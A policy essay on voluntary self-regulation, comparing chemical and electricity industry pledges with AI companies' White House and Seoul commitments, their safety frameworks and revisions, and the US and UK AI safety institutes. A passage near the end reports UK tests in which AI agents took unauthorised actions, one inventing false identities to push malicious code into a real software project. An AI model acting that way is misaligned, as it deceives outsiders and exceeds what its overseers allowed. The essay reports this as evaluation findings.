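The chemical industry tried something similar in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the worst ones damaged the reputation of them all. The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

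*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no results for companies to achieve. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could in practice have satisfied it by using less office paper. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the Chemical Manufacturers Association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

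The chemical industry's earlier pledge was weak, but it committed companies to more than the 2023 White House commitments did. It included detailed codes, a yearly report on each code, and a designated recipient for the reports.

There were good reasons to think the programme might succeed anyway. Executives who met regularly could embarrass the laggards, new values might spread through the firms, and companies could learn cheaper ways to reduce waste. The opposite theory was that a company with a bad record would join to improve its image and then do nothing. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the members who most need a better image, and moral hazard when members make less effort because nobody can see what they do. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, since a company that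 does nothing still benefits from the industry's better reputation.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, to decide between the theories. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

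The programme was more likely to attract large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining led firms to improve faster, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The dirtiest firms may have joined in good faith, since they had the most to learn, but their greater tendency to join meant that the public could not take membership as a sign that a firm was cleaner.

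A later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), compared member firms' plants with statistically similar plants of non-members and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. The industry as a whole still became cleaner over the years, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

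All these findings depended on the Toxic Release Inventory. Both members and non-members had to report their emissions by law, so researchers could check members' promises against the reported figures. Wang and colleagues had no comparable data for AI companies.

### What the better programmes had

Some voluntary programmes do seem to work. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures and sets no limit on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after adjusting for each facility's past record and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to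 seek a certificate.

The most obvious difference is that an outside auditor must visit a facility before it can be certified, and return for it to stay certified. That does not prove that audits explain the different results, since facilities seek certificates individually, often because customers want them, whereas chemical firms joined Responsible Care as part of their trade association membership.

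Andrew King reached a similar view after further work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says effective programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum in which members can change the rules. The White House commitments came with some threat of regulation and led companies to join forums, but they had no impartial evaluation until academics volunteered one.

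Responsible Care changed in this direction. By 2002 the industry could tell its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He is not a neutral judge of that, but a trade association would plausibly respond to published evidence that its main programme was not working. If so, a weak pledge may be worth having when somebody can measure its results and embarrass its sponsors into strengthening it.

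### Early and late joiners

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average. The eight that signed in September averaged 45%, and Apple, the only company to sign in 2024, scored 13%. An earlier pledge by American electricity companies produced a similar pattern.

In 1993 President Clinton pledged to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Electricity companies feared regulation, so their trade associations negotiated a voluntary programme, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. Each company set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department read the reports but imposed no penalties, and a company could leave whenever it liked. By 2000 companies had signed 124 agreements, which covered about 60% of the industry's 1990 emissions.

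*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared participants and non-participants among 132 companies that generated 61% of the country's electricity. The early joiners, which enrolled at a March 1995 ceremony attended by Vice President Gore, reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants. The late joiners did not, and participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants.

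The early joiners had helped to design the programme. They also faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators and were better known. The late joiners had invested less in reducing pollution, and signing gave them a way to avoid criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge. When critics penalise a company for staying out but do not check what members do, the company can escape criticism with little effort by joining.

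The AI scores fit this pattern, and they fit it better without the points that companies received by default. The July group then scores about 68% and the September group about 38%. The July group's extra time to publish documents hardly explains the difference, because it signed only two months earlier and both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing business practices were closer to what the commitments required.

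The date of signing may have mattered less than the kind of company that signed. Six of the seven companies that signed in July were also members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models. These six averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum membership itself earned up to two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of the difference. Inflection, the one July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score also suggests that signing early mattered less. The White House organised each round, so a September signature may mean only that officials contacted the company in September, whereas late joiners of Climate Challenge had chosen to wait.

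The two studies also measure different things. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners reduced their emissions more than companies that had promised nothing, while Wang and colleagues found only that early signatories published more evidence than later ones. The AI scores are therefore compatible with the idea that late joiners sign for appearances, but they do not test it. Testing it would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after July 2023.

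Both pledges depended on the belief that regulation would follow if they failed. The Department of Energy said that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares such bargains in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and concludes that companies carry them out when regulators can credibly commit to the goals. Regulators are less credible where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy. By this standard, American presidents are in a poor position, because they can announce that binding rules are coming but need Congress to pass a statute, and their successors may not want one.

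## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), briefly repeats the eight White House promises and adds stronger ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

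The companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". They could change their approach if they published the change and their reasons. The commitments did not make anyone responsible for checking any of this.

The output of the commitments is a published framework, and the intended outcome is that companies hold back models that are too dangerous. A company could have a framework for years before building such a model.

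### Twenty signatories, twelve frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that shows which signatories have published a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and recorded their dates. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
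| Published between the two summits | Naver, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Published around the opening of the Paris summit | xAI (a draft), Cohere |
| Published a week late | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish their frameworks. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the week before the Paris summit, and xAI published its draft on the summit's first day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserve less credit for keeping this promise, since they already had frameworks when they made it.

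The deadline had almost no effect once it had passed. Apart from Nvidia, no company that missed it had published a framework by September 2026, when Zhu still counted the same twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, confirms that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had not published one by June 2026.

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats both as failures to keep the promise, so it counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken it. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu.

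Some of these companies may have had no model advanced enough for the other commitments to apply, but the promise to publish had no such exception. When Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported Mistral's failing grade in the Index, Mistral replied that the grading penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This reply concerns who should apply safeguards and does not explain why Mistral never published the document it had promised.

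### What the published frameworks contain

Many of the twelve frameworks lack something the companies promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had published what they promised.

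Even a framework with a threshold may do little to restrict the company that wrote it. In 2025, xAI's rule for releasing a model included a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still meet this requirement. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Vague wording is the more common problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the paper concluded that the vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

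The evidence that companies follow their frameworks comes mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. The institute's Index lists Meta as having done the same, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. The institute says it cannot verify such claims.

There is at least some outside evidence that safety frameworks can affect companies' decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of its third safety level, although it had not established that the model needed them. In 2026 it held back its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave something up in both cases, and its decisions are close to what the Seoul commitments were supposed to produce.

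A company could also follow its framework fully and still not keep people safe. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that frameworks test whether a model stays within limits set by its developer, while the danger depends on the whole system of users, tools and other software around it. A model might pass every test on its own and then do damage when a customer connects it to a power plant. The argument applies to any test of a single component, but it is a good reason not to treat compliance as proof of safety.

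### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to provide the safeguards.

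Version 2.0, in October 2024, was softer. If Anthropic could not immediately provide the safeguards for its third level, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and another senior officer could approve simpler measures if these gave the same level of assurance. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Zhu found no mention of the softer wording in the company's account of the revision. But Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training if a model became too capable for the security then in place.

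Version 3.0 removed that requirement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and adds a safety roadmap, regular reports on the risks of its models, and external review of those reports. An appendix about competitors keeps a limited form of the pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

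A company in the lead can wait more easily than its competitors can, so the new promise applies when it is easiest to keep. Waiting also does the most good then, because a company in the middle of the pack cannot keep a dangerous capability out of the world by pausing alone.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses this as a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them pause, but each loses ground by pausing alone. GovAI also discusses perverse incentives in the old policy. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, the people who decide whether a model has crossed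 it have a strong reason to say it hasn't.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop.

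In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asked how far this broke promises. Readers of Karnofsky's essay on the discussion site LessWrong disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause even if other developers did not. One thought it odd to read an unqualified promise to delay as if it ended with "unless other groups are not also delaying".

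Karnofsky is right that the policy included a warning. But the warning did not cancel the impression that the rest of the policy created, and Anthropic benefited from that impression. People may have joined the company, or trusted it more than its rivals, because they believed it would stop.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February revision, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. Max Tegmark signed it, although the institute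 he chairs had given Anthropic the best grade of any company that summer. That grade was only a C+, which is compatible with calling the company unsafe.

Anthropic has since published four more versions, most recently version 3.4 in July 2026, each with a redline, a copy marking every change. Zhu traced the first of these revisions in full and found that 56 of 61 commitments were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. Version 3.0 had changed far more, and it is the only revision since version 2.1 that Anthropic published without a redline.

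### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other leading American developers have also loosened their frameworks, and each has given competitors' behaviour some role in its decisions.

| Company and date | A commitment that became weaker | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Enabling outside research and government access for testing became discretionary | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones |
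| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The threshold for speeding up AI research lost its numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate | DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose |
| Meta, April 2026 | The rule for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Meta's 2025 version counted only dangers that its model would "uniquely enable" |

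Each competitor rule is reasonable on its own, because withholding a model that helps people make a weapon protects few people if another company has already released a similar one. Together, the rules could produce a chain reaction in which one careless release allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, and a second model with relaxed safeguards makes DeepMind's next model appear to add less risk. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for what competitors do.

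Meta also narrowed the scope of its framework in March 2025, when it replaced the file without changing the version number. The old text covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The new text dropped the words "match or", so it no longer covered a model that only equalled the best. This scope is narrower than Meta had promised, because the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

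In Zhu's totals, which cover twelve revisions by seven companies, 230 of 306 significant changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share suggests that weakening is normal, but it excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. If every addition counts as an improvement, weakening makes up only 48% of all significant changes. Neither percentage is a good measure of safety, because both count a promise to stop training a dangerous model the same as a promise to hold a meeting every six months.

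Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For 64% of changes, they could not, although in about half of those cases the account named the general subject. Readers could not identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments from these accounts, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any revision.

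Companies may change their approach under the Seoul text only if they tell the public what changed and why. Anthropic explained at length why it had stopped promising to pause, so it arguably complied on that point. The smaller changes that companies never mentioned, and all of xAI's changes, are clearer breaches.

These figures need some caution because versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, did most of the initial classification and all of the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu independently classified the changes. Different models agreed well on which commitments had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. Zhu quotes the old and new wording of the most important examples, so readers can judge those themselves.

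### Reports that came after the model

A safety framework is more useful if the public can see the results of its tests when a model comes out. Several times in 2025, companies released a model and published its safety report later or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on its safety tests, about three weeks later. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google said that it had tested the model and that the release was only experimental. However, the public could already use the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

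OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, but it did not publish a model card until August. In the meantime, one of xAI's advisers said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also promised the final version of its safety framework within three months of the February draft but took six.

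None of this shows that the companies skipped the tests, but a late report prevents outsiders from objecting before release, when an objection would be most useful. Google's and OpenAI's answers also depended on labels the companies had chosen themselves, a loophole the White House commitments had too.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk. The number of lapses companies admit is a poor way to rank them, because a company that reports small failures looks worse than one that reports nothing.

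### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Most promises in these frameworks concern procedures. OpenAI made an unusual promise of resources in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

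Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited half a dozen people who said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to providing 20%.

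OpenAI described the promise differently that summer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI also told US senators that it had never intended the commitment for one team alone. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But that announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, a much narrower subject than safety. Work to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice would count under the later description but probably not under the original one.

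The amount is just as unclear. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled it each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of the initial capacity, used once, is 20 units, or 1.3% of the total. A fifth of the initial capacity set aside every year is 80 units, or 5.3%. A fifth of everything, as Altman's version suggests, is 300 units, or 20%. The real growth rate was different, but any fast growth produces large differences between these readings.

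If the people who spoke to Fortune are right, OpenAI gave the Superalignment team a mandate without the resources to carry it out, even though the company was wealthy. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how it divided computing power among projects, but it has not. The four years end in July 2027, so on the more generous readings of its promise, the company could still keep it by devoting a lot of computing power to safety near the end. That would help little with the work of the researchers who needed the computing power in 2023.

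### Learning or failure

A company that never revised its framework would be irresponsible, because companies wrote the first versions before anyone knew much about testing for these dangers. But a company that weakens a promise because keeping it is expensive will also say it has learned something, so the two kinds of revision are hard to tell apart.

The first thing to examine is why a commitment changed. If tests had shown that a danger was smaller than feared, or that a cheaper safeguard worked as well, weakening the commitment would be a sign of learning. Anthropic argued that pausing unilaterally would do too little good, not that AI had become less dangerous. But it already had powerful competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

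A better argument for Anthropic is that it had learned something about governments. A promise to pause can serve as a model for rules that later bind everyone, and it makes more sense if such rules are coming. By 2026 they had partly arrived. GovAI notes that company frameworks had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But no law made all the leading developers pause together. In Sabatier and Mazmanian's terms, the policy's causal theory had turned out to be half right. It is fair to say that Anthropic learned from this, although it learned that the central promise would not be kept.

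Anthropic also said that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels, which could be foresight or could mean that the company dropped the promise shortly before it became hard to keep. An earlier revision raises the same doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its third safety level had to keep out, eight days before it released the first model under that level. It published the change, but a revision so close to a release needs a better explanation than one made a year earlier.

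Companies that revise their frameworks because they are learning should sometimes find that they had promised too little. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is consistent with this, since it strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. OpenAI's 2025 revision is not, since 30 of its 32 significant changes to existing commitments weakened them.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat from pausing had moved the goalposts and undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. However, the companies' own documents confirm the reviewers' description of what changed.

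Dropping the pause was a reversal, and more staff, more money or clearer wording would not have prevented it. Only a law or outside assessors with access to the company can protect against this kind of change, by giving someone else a say in it. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside assessors, who can publish their findings but cannot block a revision to the companies' safety frameworks.

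Under the new policy, Anthropic has promised to wait if it gains a clear lead with a model whose risks it cannot show to be contained. Waiting would be good evidence that the 2026 revision replaced an unrealistic promise with one the company meant, but if Anthropic instead decides that its lead is not significant, the critics will have been right.

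## The US and UK AI safety institutes

Much of the evidence about the AI safety pledges of 2023 and 2024 came from the companies that made the pledges. An AI safety institute gives a government independent evidence, because its staff test the models and have no commercial stake in them. The US and UK institutes both date from November 2023, and neither has ever had a legal right to access the models it tests. Three years later, the UK institute was publishing its results and briefing the prime minister, while the US institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing.

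### Three names in three years

The US Commerce Department created the American institute at President Biden's direction. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Commerce Department asked the institute's first leaders to write safety guidelines, consult civil society and business, and work with allies. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public access to any results and left out other leading developers.

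President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the day he took office in January 2025, but the US institute remained. In February, the administration targeted it in mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). A new institute has few other employees, since probationary employees are mostly recent hires, whom the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes as easy to dismiss. As of March, the institute had escaped the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise.

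In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The daily work changed less than the name, as staff continued to test models, published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

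In autumn 2026, the US institute received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

The institute has changed leaders as well as its name. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Axios's *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* cites a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor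 "in the coming weeks". In November the director of NIST was still running CAISI as well.

### What $10 million has to cover

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, Transformer had put the US institute's funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

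The two reports use different American budget figures because only one includes a loan. Congress provides the US institute with $10 million a year. The institute also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, which brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The reports imply roughly the same British budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the US institute can rely on, because the loan runs out.

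The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one. The American institute lacks staff more than skill, since Transformer describes its specialists as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST, the American institute's parent agency, had lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office. NIST's information technology laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Officials there said they were concentrating on the administration's priorities, which include AI, so the cuts may have hurt other work more.

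Meanwhile the institute's workload grew. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If it spent its whole regular budget on testing these five companies' models, it would have $2 million a year per company and nothing left for its other jobs, which include testing foreign models, supporting standards and coordinating other agencies on AI risks. No statute assigns it any of these duties. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

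### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave much of the work on frontier models to other agencies. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks that measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

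The developer of a covered model can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

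The order sets a maximum of thirty days for access but no minimum, so a company that offered a weekend would apparently be taking part. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model, and it has no penalty for refusing. According to the Congressional Research Service, dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

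In practice, declining a voluntary review might be risky. Ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a suspected security flaw, and Anthropic suspended access to them until it had strengthened their safeguards. Competitors that saw this may feel some pressure to agree to a review.

The order does not name the American testing institute. The lead agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, on the overall scheme, and BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Department off that list. The NSA does not have to consult NIST's director or the Commerce Department when it decides which models to cover. The government gave the NSA this central decision even though it already had a specialist testing body with agreements with five developers.

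Involving the NSA makes sense because it has far more experience of cyberattacks and can handle secret information. But the order provides no new money, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for a new clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, so this part of the order is an unfunded mandate by the budget-line test.

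Although many agencies were involved, they produced a framework for the reviews on time or nearly so. The order gave them until 1 August, and on 4 August the White House showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies. The Oakland model would have predicted a longer wait. It probably helped that the president had set a deadline and that the agencies had to write a document rather than build something.

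### The institute stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. The *Journal*'s headline referred to growing national-security concerns. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight within the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

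The security argument has some force. A report on exactly which systems a model can break into might help an attacker choose a model and a target. Developers could also train their models to do well on a test whose contents they knew, which would make its results less informative.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, still objected in a letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. The second point is particularly strong because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them. Withholding findings about their flaws therefore hides little from attackers, but may leave a hospital that uses one of the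 models unaware of the danger.

The administration paused the reports altogether, and they had not resumed by November. It could have kept only the details of dangerous capabilities secret and published the rest. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports were paused.

The new framework is secret too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish it and that it was unclear whether the version companies saw in August was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". When a scheme is voluntary and secret, outsiders cannot find out who took part, what the test was or whether a model passed.

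A secret review can still be checked independently. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the necessary expertise can catch its mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department and do not depend on AI companies for money. She would also have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Her plan would take extra time, which would be hard to find if a review lasts at most 30 days.

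In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that political staff might alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought the institute might gain prominence and money from being closer to the president. Both effects are possible, but without published reports, outsiders would struggle to detect political interference with the findings.

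### What Britain built

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too has changed its name, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it has seen a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. According to the institute, its early work included building one of the world's largest teams for evaluating AI safety, releasing a free software framework that others could use for their own tests, and reporting results from tests of four large language models.

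The institute has kept publishing since. One of its studies found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap suggests how long a government has between the first appearance of a dangerous skill and its free distribution. *Science* published another of the institute's studies, on how AI models persuade people.

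In July 2026 the institute ran AI agents through 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented false identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer such actions. Some of the agents reached real people outside the test, which shows that a testing institute can itself create risks.

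The companies' safety reports allow a rough comparison of the two institutes. Transformer found that the reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American one. The American institute may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not list or could not disclose. Even so, developers could fix the listed vulnerabilities before more people used the models, which is good evidence that the British institute's work was useful to them, and more direct evidence than the institute's own publications would be.

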